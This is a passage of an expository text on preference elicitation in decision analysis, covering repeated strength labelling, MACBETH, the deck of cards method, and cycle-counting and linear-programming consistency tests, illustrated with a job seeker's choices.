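Under Assumption 5, an exchange with a higher number is always strictly larger, and two exchanges labeled 0 are equally large. The assumption allows exchanges with the same positive number to differ in size. Two exchanges are incomparable under the assumption exactly when at least one of them is labeled c.

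Under Assumption 6, if she gives the same number to two exchanges of different size, she must have used every number from 1 to r at least once. If ab and cd differ in size, for example, she cannot call both "weak" while leaving "medium" unused.

By Proposition 4, if Assumptions 4 and 5 hold, everything the analyst records is true, whatever the number of labels, and the recorded system is consistent if the respondent's preferences are. If Assumption 6 also holds and the respondent labels every pair, a large enough number of labels will recover her full preference system.

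The proof uses n² + 1 labels for n consequences, which is 17 for four and 101 for ten. Fewer labels are enough, because only strict preferences receive positive numbers, and ten consequences have at most 45 strict preferences. If 45 labels are available and two exchanges of different size share one, at most 44 labels are in use, which Assumption 6 rules out. Two exchanges with the same label must therefore be equally large, and the analyst can add them to R2 as ties. By the same argument, six labels are enough for four consequences.

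The weakest point is the treatment of the label c, which makes an exchange incomparable with every other exchange. Earlier, the job seeker could not say whether living near her family (ab) mattered more than having some work (cd). To record this, she has to label one of the two exchanges c, say ab, which also discards its comparisons with the other four. Even if she is sure that ab is smaller than bc, R2 will not contain that comparison.

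Labels also make it harder to skip questions. If the job seeker calls ab weak and bc medium, she prefers a to c by transitivity, but the label for ac could be medium or strong. The analyst cannot add the labels because they are ordinal. He can infer a label only at the top of the scale. If bd is strong, ad must be strong too. The job seeker therefore labels five or six pairs, whereas three timed answers were enough under Assumption 2. The analyst could give c to every pair he infers, but he would lose their comparisons. Eliciting labels for ten consequences takes up to 45 questions, twice as many as the ranking alone but far fewer than 211.

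### Verbal categories and blank cards

Decision analysts have used strength labels since the early 1990s in a method called MACBETH ("Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique"). *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004) describes it as a way to quantify how attractive options are from qualitative judgements alone. MACBETH's inventors wanted to avoid asking people to compare two pairs at once, which is also the reason for eliciting labels.

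The decision maker places the difference between two options in one of seven categories: no difference, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme. The job seeker could put each of her six exchanges in a different positive category, from extreme for ad to very weak for ab, which would settle all 15 comparisons between them.

With ten consequences there are 45 exchanges, so some have to share a category. Six categories can settle at most 843 of the 990 comparisons, when the exchanges are spread as evenly as possible. Three labels settle at most 675. The ranking already settles 450, many of which the labels also settle, so the labels settle fewer new comparisons than these totals.

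MACBETH handles hesitation better than the label c does. According to Bana e Costa (2008), its software accepts judgements that cover several neighbouring categories, such as "strong or very strong", so a person unsure between these two can still record that the exchange is larger than a moderate one. MACBETH also uses linear programming to calculate a single numerical scale and has a procedure for conflicting judgements. Jansen and colleagues instead keep every utility function that fits the answers.

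Blank cards give the analyst strengths that he can add. In the deck of cards method, the decision maker lays out cards in order of preference and inserts blank cards between them to show how far apart they are. No blank card between two neighbours means a difference of one unit, one blank card means two units, and so on. Corrente, Figueira and Greco (2020), in *Pairwise comparison tables within the deck of cards method*, extend this to pairs that are not neighbours. If e(xy) is the number of blank cards between x and y, the numbers must satisfy

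e(xz) = e(xy) + e(yz) + 1.

With a unit of 10, the job seeker would put one card between a and b, four between b and c, and two between c and d. The rule then gives 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 cards between a and c, which is seven units, or 70. Assumption 2 imposes the same additivity on the reciprocals of times, but here the decision maker states the numbers and can see and correct them. She has to give exact ratios between exchanges, but Corrente and colleagues also accept intervals and missing entries, which helps.

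### How steadily people use labels

There seems to be little direct evidence on whether people give the same pair the same strength label twice. The closest evidence concerns the label 0. In one experiment, 113 people chose the longer of two lines for a material reward and could ask for a coin flip instead. They faced each choice five times under identical conditions. People asked for the coin flip at least once in 518 sets of five choices, but all five times in only three of those sets. One line was always longer, so a coin flip was never a report of exact equality. Still, the result suggests that an analyst should not rely on a single answer of "equally good".

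For positive labels, Assumption 5 requires the job seeker to keep the same boundaries within one interview, but not from one interview to the next. Suppose she calls any exchange above 75 strong on Monday and any exchange above 65 strong on Tuesday, so that the label for ac changes from medium to strong. Both sets of labels are true, and the only loss is that Tuesday's settle 11 comparisons instead of 12.

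If a boundary between labels moves during the interview, she can give false information. She might call bd, at 80, medium early on and later call ac, at 70, strong. R2 would then imply that ac is larger than bd, and therefore that ab is larger than cd. An analyst who used this to choose between an even chance of a or d and an even chance of b or c would wrongly recommend the first.

People may also leave part of the scale unused. If the job seeker reserves "strong" for something better than any of these four outcomes, she has only two labels left for six exchanges, and two labels can settle at most nine comparisons. This violates Assumption 6 but not Assumption 5, so the analyst's records are still true. Showing her all the consequences before the first question should help with both problems, because she can then set the boundaries between labels with the best and worst in mind.

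Adding labels settles more comparisons, but it also puts more exchanges close to a boundary between labels, where a small shift in judged strength changes the label. An analyst can keep the number of labels small by using further rounds to ask again about pairs that received the same label.

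## Repeated labelling and the comparison of label sequences

With ten consequences, recovering every comparison of strength in a single round may take 45 labels, far more than most people could tell apart. Jansen and colleagues therefore propose labelling in rounds. After the first round, the decision maker relabels the pairs that received the same label, comparing them only with one another. For example, if the job seeker has called both ad and bd strong, she next grades those two against each other. The rounds continue until pairs that share a label must be equally strong. Two labels are then enough for any number of consequences, although more labels usually mean fewer rounds.

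Over the rounds, each pair receives a sequence of labels, which Jansen and colleagues call its label history. The analyst compares these sequences lexicographically, so a later label matters only when all earlier labels are equal.

### The procedure line by line

Algorithm 2 starts from the n consequences and a number of positive labels r, which must be at least 2. The labels 0, c and n keep their earlier meanings: a tie, a preference of unknown strength, and no preference in that direction. The thirteen lines of the algorithm amount to these steps:

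1. Put all n² ordered pairs into one group and give every pair an empty sequence (lines 1 and 2).
2. Take each group in turn. The decision maker labels every pair in it, judging strength only against the other pairs in the group, and the analyst adds each label to the end of that pair's sequence (lines 3 to 6).
3. If a group has at most r pairs, it is finished (lines 7 and 8).
4. If the decision maker has left any of the labels 1 to r unused in a group, it is finished too (lines 9 and 10).
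5. Split every unfinished group by the labels she has just given, so that the pairs with label 1 form one new group, the pairs with label 2 another, and so on. Pairs with 0, c or n join no new group. Return to step 2 unless no groups are left (line 11).
6. Build R1 from the first labels, in the same way as with a single round (line 12).
7. Build R2 from the whole sequences. It contains (xy, zw) if the sequence of xy is lexicographically at least as high as the sequence of zw. Pairs with c or n take no part (line 13).

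The job seeker's first group contains sixteen ordered pairs. She only has to grade the six improvements, because the analyst can fill in n for the six losses and 0 for the four pairs that match a consequence with itself. Using three labels, she calls ad and bd strong (3), ac and bc medium (2), and cd and ab weak (1). The group has more than three members and she has used all three labels, so neither stopping condition applies. The analyst splits the six improvements into three groups of two, and the job seeker grades each group separately.

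| Exchange | True size | First label | Second label | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ad | 100 | 3 | 2 | (3, 2) |
| bd | 80 | 3 | 1 | (3, 1) |
| ac | 70 | 2 | 2 | (2, 2) |
| bc | 50 | 2 | 1 | (2, 1) |
| cd | 30 | 1 | 2 | (1, 2) |
| ab | 20 | 1 | 1 | (1, 1) |

All three groups now have at most three members, so the procedure ends after twelve labels. The lexicographic order of the sequences is ad, bd, ac, bc, cd, ab, which is the true order of the strengths. Second labels can be compared only within a group. The exchanges ad, ac and cd all have a second label of 2, although ad is more than three times as large as cd. She could also have given ad a 3 in the second round, since it only needs a higher label than bd.

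The first round left three comparisons open, and an analyst could have inferred all three by assuming that the subject has a utility function. In the second round she makes these comparisons herself, so the analyst gets her answers without that assumption and can compare them with the inferred ones.

Ties work in the same way. Suppose someone's utilities for a, b, c and d are 100, 70, 30 and 0. The utility differences are then 100 for ad, 70 for ac and bd, 40 for bc, and 30 for ab and cd. He might label ad strong, ac and bd medium, and the other three weak. In the second round he gives ac and bd the same label, and he gives bc a stronger label than ab and cd, which again share one. The label sequences of ac and bd are identical, as are those of ab and cd, so R2 contains both ties. The printed algorithm would also have him label ad in a group of its own, but labelling a group of one adds no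 information, so he can skip it.

### Why the analyst can stop

Both stopping conditions rely on Assumption 6, which prohibits the decision maker from giving exchanges of different sizes the same label while another label is unused.

If a group has an unused label, exchanges in it that share a label must therefore be equally large, and labelling them again would be pointless. Labelling again is also pointless under the condition on size. If two members of a group of at most r share a label, at least one label must be unused, so the same reasoning applies. If no two members share a label, the labels have already put the whole group in order.

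The size condition matters only when a group has exactly r members and each gets a different label. Without it, each member would form a group of one and finish a round later, so the condition saves labels but isn't needed for a correct result.

The algorithm sometimes runs an unnecessary second round. If the job seeker had six labels and gave each exchange its own, the analyst would know the full order after the first round. But the algorithm counts all sixteen ordered pairs, including the losses and the four pairs that match a consequence with itself. Because sixteen is more than six and every label has been used, it goes on to a second round with six groups of one. An analyst who counts only the pairs with positive labels can stop after the first round.

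### Comparing sequences of different lengths

Groups can finish in different rounds, so some sequences are longer than others. No sequence is ever the beginning of a different sequence, so comparing them doesn't require the special rule that a dictionary needs for words like "car" and "carpet".

This is because any two pairs start in the same group and stay together as long as they get the same labels. While they are together they also stop together, since the stopping conditions apply to whole groups. Their sequences are therefore identical unless the pairs get different labels in some round. Both pairs receive a label in that round, so the sequences differ at a position that both have. Pairs labelled 0, c or n in the first round never enter a second, so a sequence that begins with one of these labels has length one.

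Jansen and colleagues draw the rounds as a tree with a branch for every label. Each exchange ends at a tip, and reading the tips from one side to the other gives the order of strengths. The tree resembles Fraser's preference trees, except that each split comes from the decision maker's labels instead of a statement about the outcomes.

This property also makes R2 transitive. The analyst can add zeros to the shorter sequences until all have the same length without changing the order, because the first difference always comes before the zeros. The earlier proof for sequences of equal length then applies. Mandler proves more generally that if each criterion is complete and transitive, applying the criteria in order of priority gives a complete and transitive relation. Here the criterion for each round is which exchange has the higher label in that round.

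So R2 is transitive whatever the decision maker answers, even if she picks labels at random. If she compared exchanges directly, carelessness might produce a cycle, with ab larger than bc, bc larger than cd, and cd larger than ab. Comparing label sequences can't produce a cycle, so the absence of cycles in R2 is not evidence that she answered carefully. R1 can contain cycles, since she can give positive labels to ab, bc and ca. Even though R2 is transitive, there may be no utility function that reproduces it. For example, her sequences might put cd above ab and ac above bd.

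### Why the procedure recovers the true preferences

Jansen and colleagues state in Proposition 5 that Algorithm 2 ends with the decision maker's true preference system for two or more positive labels, if her labels meet the assumptions of label elicitation in every group she sees (Assumption 7).

The procedure must end because a group continues only if the decision maker has used all r labels in it, so each new group is smaller than the one it came from.

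R1 is correct because it depends only on her first-round labels, which by Assumption 4 match her preferences, ties and incomparabilities.

For R2, take two exchanges whose sequences consist of numbers.

- If the sequences differ, look at the first position where they do. The two exchanges had the same labels until then, so they were in the same group when she gave them different ones. By Assumption 5, applied to that group, the exchange with the higher label is strictly larger.
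- If the sequences are identical and consist of a single 0, both exchanges are swaps between equally good consequences, so they are equally large.
- If the sequences are identical and consist of positive labels, the exchanges were together in their last group. That group met one of the stopping conditions, so they are equally large.

The order of the sequences therefore matches the true order of strengths in every case. The remaining exchanges, those with the label c, are incomparable with all others by Assumption 5, and R2 correctly contains no comparisons that involve them.

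The proposition is less general than it sounds because Assumption 5 requires that, under the true preferences, each exchange be comparable either with every other exchange or with none. This excludes the job seeker who can compare ab with everything except cd.

Repeated labelling suggests a better way to handle her case than labelling ab with c from the start. She could call both exchanges weak in the first round and answer c when asked to grade them against each other. Jansen and colleagues have no rule for this, because their assumptions rule out c after the first round. The analyst could add a rule that an exchange labelled c in a later round is incomparable only with the other exchanges that had the same labels until then. R2 would then keep the comparisons of ab with ad, bd, ac and bc, and would still be transitive.

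### How many rounds it takes

When a group continues, each of the r labels has gone to at least one pair. The largest new group therefore has at least r − 1 fewer members than the old one, which happens when r − 1 labels go to one pair each and the remaining label goes to all the rest. Starting from n² pairs, no group has more than n² − k(r − 1) members after k rounds. Once that number is at most r, one more round is enough. Jansen and colleagues conclude that the procedure takes at most

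max{1, ⌈(n² − r)/(r − 1)⌉ + 1}

rounds, where the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. For ten consequences and six labels, this is ⌈94/5⌉ + 1 = 20.

The bound is loose because it counts all n² ordered pairs, including the losses and the pairs that match a consequence with itself, which drop out after the first round. A decision maker with a strict ranking gives positive labels to only m = n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If m > r, the same argument with m in place of n² gives the bound ⌈(m − r)/(r − 1)⌉ + 1. For m = 45 and r = 6, this is ⌈39/5⌉ + 1 = 9. If m = r, the formula gives one round, but the printed algorithm can take two, as in the example with six labels for six exchanges.

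Nine rounds would still be a bad outcome. To reach nine, the decision maker would have to give 40 of the 45 exchanges the same label in the first round, 35 of the remaining 40 the same label in the second, and so on. Leaving out groups of one, she would give 45 + 40 + 35 + … + 5 = 225 labels, more than the 211 questions needed to elicit the ranking and the strengths directly.

If she uses the labels evenly, three rounds are enough. The first divides the 45 exchanges into three groups of eight and three of seven. The second divides each of these into groups of one or two, and the third puts the groups of two in order. She gives at most 3 × 45 = 135 labels, or 108 if the analyst leaves groups of one out of the third round.

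| Labels (r) | Bound with n² | Bound for a strict ranking | Rounds, even use | Labels given, even use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99 | 44 | 6 | 251 |
| 3 | 50 | 22 | 4 | 171 |
| 6 | 20 | 9 | 3 | 108 |
| 7 | 17 | 8 | 2 | 90 |

The table is for ten consequences, and its last column leaves out groups of one. The rounds under even use are the fewest possible if all 45 exchanges differ in size, because k rounds with r labels can produce at most r^k different sequences. Two rounds produce at most 36 sequences with six labels and 49 with seven, so MACBETH, with six positive categories, has one too few to finish in two rounds. With two labels, each round is a yes/no criterion, and the six rounds match Mandler's count of log2(45) rounded up. In the worst case with two labels, the decision maker picks out one exchange at a time and assigns 1,034 labels over 44 rounds.

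When the job seeker has fewer labels to choose from, the analyst can also infer more of her answers, which Jansen and colleagues count as an advantage of the method. Suppose she has only two labels, and she calls bc strong and ab and cd weak. Each of ac, bd and ad includes bc, so it is at least as large and must be strong too. Her three answers determine all six labels and the ranking, whereas with three labels she had to give five or six answers. The analyst can also infer that any exchange inside a weak one is weak. In later rounds both inferences work only within a group, so they help less as the groups shrink.

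Jansen and colleagues accept that repeated labelling may take more answers than a single round, but they argue that each answer is easier with only a few labels and that the result is complete however few labels there are.

### Whether people rescale their labels

The argument depends mostly on Assumption 7. In its full form, the assumption covers every set of ordered pairs, and the job seeker's sixteen pairs form 65,536 such sets, but the procedure needs it only for the groups that come up. Jansen and colleagues describe the adjustment as conditioning the labels on new information. The job seeker has just called ad and bd strong, and now she has to call one of them less strong than the other, on a scale that applies only to these two.

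If she doesn't rescale the labels, she will call both ad and bd strong again. The group has only two members, so the analyst stops and enters them in R2 as equally large. But ad must be larger, because it includes bd and she prefers a to b. Failing to rescale therefore tends to produce false ties.

Even the first round can go wrong in this way. Suppose another job seeker finds all three posts about equally attractive and dreads having none, with utilities of 100, 96, 90 and 0. His exchanges ad, bd and cd have sizes 100, 96 and 90, while ac, bc and ab have sizes 10, 6 and 4. He would naturally call the first three strong and the other three weak. Because he doesn't use the label "medium", the procedure stops after one round and R2 contains ad, bd and cd as ties, as if he had no preference between the three posts. To satisfy Assumption 6, he must call some exchange medium even though it doesn't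 seem medium to him. The assumption treats the labels as places in an order, which is not what "strong" and "weak" normally mean. Plain numbers might mislead people less, provided the analyst explains the rule.

Experiments on rating scales suggest that people often leave labels unused. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort integers into five categories. Each person sorted nine sets of 30 numbers, which appeared one at a time. At least one category was empty in 137 of the 243 cases after ten numbers, and in 19 after all thirty. In a second experiment, 26 people sorted arcs of a circle by length, and the corresponding figures were 174 and 74 out of 234.

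All the integers in a set were different, so anyone who sorted ten of them into four categories must have put unequal numbers in the same category. An analyst who applied the stopping rule would record those numbers as ties. For ten consequences, the groups in the second round have seven or eight members, which is close to the ten-item stage of these experiments. But people who see items one by one, unlike a decision maker who sees the whole group at once, have a reason to keep a category in reserve. This is a weaker explanation for empty categories after thirty items, when nearly a third of the cases with arcs still had one.

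The closest evidence on rescaling comes from McDougall, Reppa and Taylor (2022), *Nudge and bias in subjective ratings*. In six experiments, 444 people rated 180 icons from 1 to 7, each person on a single characteristic. Some first saw 60 icons that all ranked high on it, some first saw 60 that all ranked low, and the rest saw a mixture throughout. When people rated visual appeal or complexity, the average rating of the first 60 icons was about the same in all three conditions. They had stretched the scale to fit the icons they saw, as Assumption 7 requires. When they rated how pleasant the icons were, how cheerful the icons made them feel, or how well the icons matched their meanings, the high set got high ratings and the low set got low ones. When they rated concreteness, they stretched the scale with concrete icons but not with abstract ones.

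It isn't obvious which of these patterns to expect for strength of preference. Visual appeal is a kind of preference, but so are pleasantness and cheerfulness.

The results for the second set of icons are a clearer warning. People who had started with the high icons now saw the low ones, and vice versa, without being told of the change. If they had stretched the scale again, the two average ratings would have been close together. In all six experiments the averages were far apart, because people rated the new icons against the ones they had already seen. A decision maker in the second round of labelling is in a similar position, since she has already seen every exchange. Unlike those participants, she can be told to compare only the exchanges in front of her. That may be enough, but no experiment seems to have tested it.

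Zhang and colleagues told participants before each new set that the numbers would change, but still suspect that earlier sets influenced how people filled the categories. They also found that the number of items in each category after five items correlated with the number after thirty, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.62 for integers and 0.62 to 0.76 for arcs. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the first five items are among the thirty, but it suggests that people settle on a way of using the scale early.

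Range-frequency theory, which the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed in 1965, offers a partial explanation. According to the theory, people compromise between categories that each cover an equal part of the range and categories that each hold an equal number of items. The tendency towards equal numbers helps repeated labelling because it leads people to use the labels more evenly, but the tendency towards equal parts of the range is a problem when the sizes form clusters. For the job seeker who dreads unemployment, if the range from 4 to 100 were divided into three equal parts, the middle part would be empty.

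A simple change to the stopping rule would prevent many of the false ties. The analyst could ignore unused labels and continue until each group contains only one exchange or only exchanges that the decision maker has explicitly called equally large. This takes more questions, but the procedure would no longer rely on her using every label.

In small groups, however, labelling is very close to asking the direct questions that Jansen and colleagues wanted to avoid. Giving ad and bd different labels in a group of two is the same as saying which improvement is larger. With ten consequences and six evenly used labels, the third round consists of nine such comparisons.

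An analyst who accepts direct questions can avoid rescaling by collecting one round of labels and then sorting each group by merge insertion, which takes at most 16 questions for eight exchanges and 13 for seven. This requires 45 labels and at most 87 questions, or at most 132 answers in total, compared with 108 to 135 under repeated labelling. So Assumption 7 saves few answers, if any. Its main benefit is that the decision maker faces fewer comparisons between two exchanges.

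### Why a first-round error outweighs later answers

Two exchanges with different first labels never appear in the same group again. The analyst compares only their first labels, so no later label can change their order. With six labels, an exchange with the sequence (4, 1) ranks above one with (3, 6), even though it received the lowest label in its second group and the other received the highest.

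For ten consequences and six evenly used labels, the first round settles 843 of the 990 comparisons between exchanges, the second settles 138, and the third settles the remaining nine. Suppose that in the first round the decision maker gives the smallest exchange in what should be a group of eight a label one grade too high. It then ranks above the other seven, and she is never asked to compare it with them. Her later answers can at best put it last in its new group. The same mistake in a group of two in the third round reverses only one comparison.

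The first answers in a series tend to be the least settled. Unkelbach (2014), in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments*, points out that judges at the start of a series have not yet worked out how to map what they see onto the scale's categories. They also have a reason to avoid extreme ratings, which leave less room to stay consistent later. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with integers. After five items, 47 per cent of the lowest and highest categories were empty, compared with 30 per cent of the middle ones. If the job seeker's first question is about ad, and she cautiously calls it medium, every exchange that she later calls strong will rank above it.

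Besides showing her all the consequences beforehand, the analyst can reduce the risk by letting her revise the first labels before he splits the groups. Once every group is in order, he can also check the boundaries between first labels by asking whether the smallest exchange with each label is larger than the largest exchange with the label below. With six labels, that takes five questions. If the order within each group is right and she says yes every time, then by transitivity all 843 comparisons from the first round are also right.

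An exchange whose first label was too high normally ends up at the bottom of its group, and one whose label was too low at the top, so these questions will probably reveal the error. If she says no, he can move the exchange into the neighbouring group, find its place there, and ask about the new boundary. For the job seeker with three labels, he needs to ask only whether bd is larger than ac and whether bc is larger than cd.

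## Testing the answers for consistency

Boundary questions reveal an exchange in the wrong group, but they don't show whether all the answers fit together. An analyst can test that by checking whether any utility function could have produced them. The ranking is the easiest part to test, because a full set of strict preferences is inconsistent only if it contains a cycle.

### Counting cycles

Suppose the decision maker has compared every pair and always preferred one option to the other. If her answers contain a cycle of any length, they contain a cycle of three. To see why, take a shortest cycle, suppose it has four or more members, and let x over y and y over z be two of its steps. She has also compared x with z. If she prefers z, then x, y and z form a cycle of three. If she prefers x, leaving out y still gives a cycle. Both cases give a shorter cycle, which is a contradiction. The analyst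 therefore needs to check only triples, and ten consequences form 120 of them.

He doesn't even have to go through them one by one. In a triple without a cycle, exactly one member beats the other two, and in a cycle none does. A consequence that wins a comparisons is therefore the winner of a(a − 1)/2 triples. Adding these up and subtracting from the total number of triples gives the number of cycles of three:

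d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²),

where aᵢ is the number of comparisons that consequence i wins. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith introduced this count in 1940.

Suppose the job seeker prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, and prefers each of them to d. The win counts are 2, 2, 2 and 0, and their squares add up to 12. The first term of the formula is 4 × 3 × 7/12 = 7, and half the sum of squares is 6, so the number of circular triads is 7 − 6 = 1. If she had preferred a to c, the counts would be 3, 2, 1 and 0, their squares would add up to 14, and there would be no circular triads.

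Kendall and Babington Smith also divided d by the largest number of cycles possible, which is (n³ − n)/24 for odd n and (n³ − 4n)/24 for even n. Their coefficient of consistence is

ζ = 1 − d/d_max.

Four consequences can produce at most two cycles, so the job seeker's one cycle gives a ζ of 0.5. This is a poor score, because answering by coin toss gives the same ζ on average. Each triple has eight possible sets of answers, two of which are cycles, so random answers about four consequences produce one cycle on average. They produce no cycles three times in eight. The test is much stricter with ten consequences. Random answers then produce an average of 30 cycles out of a possible 40, a ζ of 0.25, and avoid cycles altogether about once in 9.7 million attempts.

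The number of cycles is a poor guide to the number of mistakes. If someone with a strict ranking of ten consequences gives one wrong answer, about two consequences k places apart, the mistake creates k − 1 cycles. Reversing the best and the worst creates eight cycles and lowers ζ to 0.8, while reversing two neighbours creates none, because the answers then form a different ranking. Yet people are most likely to make mistakes between neighbours, since they are more apt to reverse a choice when they are nearly indifferent. The only way to detect such a mistake is to ask the same question again.

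Kułakowski (2017), in *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties*, points out that ties let a triple violate transitivity in two further ways. The decision maker can prefer x to z and z to y but call x and y equally good, or call x equal to y and y equal to z but prefer x to z. Suppose she prefers a to b and c to d, and calls the other four pairs ties. All four triples violate transitivity, but the formula for answers without ties allows at most two violations, so ζ would be −1. Luce's threshold can explain any one of these triples, but not all the answers together. If a beats b and c beats d by more than the threshold q, the combined utility of a and c exceeds that of b and d by more than 2q. But the ties between a and d and between c and b limit this difference to at most 2q.

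Analysts still use the cycle count. Iida mentions its use in sensory tests and adapts it to tables of numerical judgements by keeping only the direction of each judgement. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) recommends ζ for rankings built from pairwise comparisons, on the grounds that it needs no answers beyond those used for the ranking. That is true only if the analyst asked more questions than the ranking required.

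### Why skipping questions hides cycles

An analyst who skips every question whose answer follows by transitivity can never find a cycle. The answer "x over y" completes a cycle only if a chain of earlier answers leads from y to x, but then "y over x" would already follow and the analyst would not have asked. Even a respondent who answers the questions in merge insertion by tossing a coin therefore ends up with a perfectly consistent ranking, and filling in the skipped pairs by transitivity gives a ζ of 1.

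A consistency test needs extra questions about pairs whose order the earlier answers already imply. With ten consequences, merge insertion leaves at least 23 such pairs. Someone who answers by tossing a coin will agree with each inferred answer half the time, so they have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five extra questions and a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten.

To find an occasional slip, the analyst should ask about pairs that are two places apart in the finished ranking. Suppose that in binary insertion the decision maker wrongly prefers x to the middle item m, when x belongs near the bottom. The analyst then compares x only with items above m. She correctly prefers all of those, so x ends up immediately above m. Asking again about x and m might reveal the slip, but she might also repeat it. If he asks about x and the item just below m, she will prefer that item and complete a cycle. Ten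 consequences have eight pairs two places apart, which brings the total to at most 30 questions, still well below the 45 needed to ask about every pair.

### Consistency by construction

García-Zamora, Labella and Figueira (2025), in *The Tournament Tree Method for preference elicitation in Multi-criteria decision-making*, use even fewer questions by arranging the items as in a knockout competition. In each match the decision maker chooses the better item and shows by how much with blank cards, as in the deck of cards method, where no cards mean a difference of one unit. The loser drops out, so n − 1 questions are enough to find the winner.

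A colleague compared her four favourite films, saying how strongly she preferred one film to the other in each pair. She preferred *Back to the Future* to *The Matrix* by two units, *The Batman* to *Rocky* by one, and *Back to the Future* to *The Batman* by four. With *Rocky* set at zero, *Back to the Future* scores 5, *The Matrix* 3 and *The Batman* 1, and the differences for the other three pairs can be found by subtraction. Ten items would need nine questions instead of the 22 for merge insertion, because each answer gives the size of the preference as well as its direction.

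García-Zamora and colleagues prove that the completed table is always consistent, meaning that the units from x to y and from y to z add up to those from x to z. This is true even if the answers are random. The four films need only three answers, each setting a different gap, so the answers cannot contradict one another. If the colleague had put no cards between the two finalists, *The Batman* would have ranked above *The Matrix*, and the table would have been just as consistent.

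The decision maker never compared those two films directly. One extra match between them would test all three of her answers, since the gap should be two units. As a different safeguard, the method's web tool shows her the final ranking and lets her rearrange it. In the published demonstration, the user swaps the films in second and third place, the two she never compared. After such a change, the tool discards the calculated strengths, and she has to lay out the cards again.

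### Testing both relations at once

Checking R1 and R2 separately for cycles isn't enough, because each can be transitive although no utility function reproduces both. Jansen and colleagues turn the search for a utility function into a linear program, which is a standard kind of problem in which a computer maximizes a quantity subject to linear conditions. Here the unknowns are the utilities, each between 0 and 1, and a margin ε, also between 0 and 1. The computer makes ε as large as possible subject to four kinds of condition:

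- u(x) = u(y) whenever x and y are tied in R1
- u(x) ≥ u(y) + ε whenever x is strictly preferred to y
- u(x) − u(y) = u(z) − u(w) whenever xy and zw are tied in R2
- u(x) − u(y) ≥ u(z) − u(w) + ε whenever xy is strictly larger than zw

The preference system is consistent if and only if the largest ε is greater than zero.

The margin ε is there because linear programs can't handle strict inequalities. Without it, giving every consequence a utility of zero would satisfy all the conditions. That solution is still allowed with the margin, but it forces ε to be zero. If the computer finds a positive ε, the accompanying utilities reproduce every strict preference and every tie. Conversely, if some utility function on the scale from 0 to 1 reproduces them all, its smallest utility gap between strictly ranked consequences is positive, because there are only finitely many answers, and ε can take that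 value.

The job seeker's case is small enough to solve by hand. Let p, q and r be the sizes of ab, bc and cd. Her order of exchanges was ad, bd, ac, bc, cd, ab, and all the conditions reduce to three:

- p ≥ ε, because she prefers a to b
- r ≥ p + ε, because cd is larger than ab
- q ≥ r + ε, because bc is larger than cd

The smallest gaps that satisfy these are p = ε, r = 2ε and q = 3ε, which add up to 6ε. The whole scale has length 1, so the largest possible ε is 1/6. The utilities of a, b, c and d are then 1, 5/6, 1/3 and 0. On a scale from 0 to 100, these are roughly 100, 83, 33 and 0, compared with her hidden utilities of 100, 80, 30 and 0. This is one of many solutions, but the program only has to show that one exists.

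Ten strictly ranked consequences, with all exchanges in strict order, give 45 conditions from R1 and 990 from R2. The analyst needs only the conditions on neighbours in each order, because these imply the others. That leaves 9 from R1 and 44 from R2, which a computer can handle immediately.

### What the margin means

Jansen and colleagues use the term granularity, written δ, for a lower limit on the margin. A system is δ-consistent if some utility function on the scale from 0 to 1 makes every strict difference at least δ. This holds exactly when the largest ε is at least δ. They compare δ to the just noticeable difference in psychology, the smallest difference a person can detect. If the job seeker could notice only differences of at least a fifth of the distance between her best and worst outcomes, her answers would require finer distinctions than she can make, since the largest margin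 is a sixth.

The highest possible margin depends on the number of consequences, so the margin does not measure how carefully she answered. Her six exchanges have six different sizes, each at least ε and at least ε apart from the next. The largest is therefore at least 6ε, and no strict order of six exchanges can have a margin above 1/6. For ten consequences with 45 exchanges of different sizes, the limit is 1/45. A margin of 0.02 would be worryingly low for four consequences but close to the best possible for ten.

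The program also tests only what the decision maker has said. An exchange labelled c adds no conditions to R2, so someone who labels every preference c passes as long as her ranking has no cycles. The program doesn't detect when her other answers settle a comparison she declined to make. If she says that bd is larger than ac but that she can't compare ab with cd, every utility function that fits the first answer makes cd larger than ab. The analyst can find such cases by calculating the smallest and largest possible values of u(c) − u(d) − (u(a) − u(b)). If both are positive, the comparison is already settled.

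Whether this is a fault depends on the standard. Pivato's *Multiutility representations for incomplete difference preorders* (2012) studies when a family of utility functions can represent an incomplete strength relation. Under that standard, R2 should contain every comparison on which the entire family agrees. Jansen and colleagues' definition requires only one function that contradicts none of her answers, which seems the better standard for a half-finished interview.

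### Scott's condition

When the largest margin is zero, the analyst needs to know which answers are to blame. The condition that Dana Scott published in 1964 provides a way to find out. Any comparison "xy is at least as large as zw" can be written without minus signs as

u(x) + u(w) ≥ u(z) + u(y).

We can select any of her answers, with repeats allowed, and add up their left sides and their right sides. If every consequence appears equally often on both sides, the two totals are equal. None of the selected answers can then be strict, because a strict one would make the total greater than itself. Scott's condition is that no selection that balances in this way contains a strict answer. The selection can also include a strict preference for x over y, written as u(x) > u(y).

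The condition is clearly necessary. It is also sufficient, because a system of linear inequalities on a finite set has no solution only if some weighted combination of them adds up to a contradiction. The condition allows repeats because the inequalities may need different weights. When the test fails, linear programming software can usually report these weights, which give a short proof of inconsistency that anyone can check by adding.

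Two answers can be enough to reveal an inconsistency. Suppose the job seeker prefers a to b but labels bd higher than ad. The labels require u(b) + u(d) > u(a) + u(d), and the ranking requires u(a) > u(b). Adding these inequalities gives the same total on both sides, which is a contradiction. Errors of this kind concern comparisons that, as Baccelli emphasizes, can be determined from the ranking alone.

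Three answers can contradict each other even when any two of them are compatible, so checking answers in pairs can miss an inconsistency. Suppose someone ranks five consequences a, b, c, d, e from best to worst and says that the difference cd is larger than ab, that de is larger than bc, and that ac is larger than ce. Since ac consists of ab and bc, and ce consists of cd and de, the first two answers imply that ce is larger than ac, which contradicts the third.

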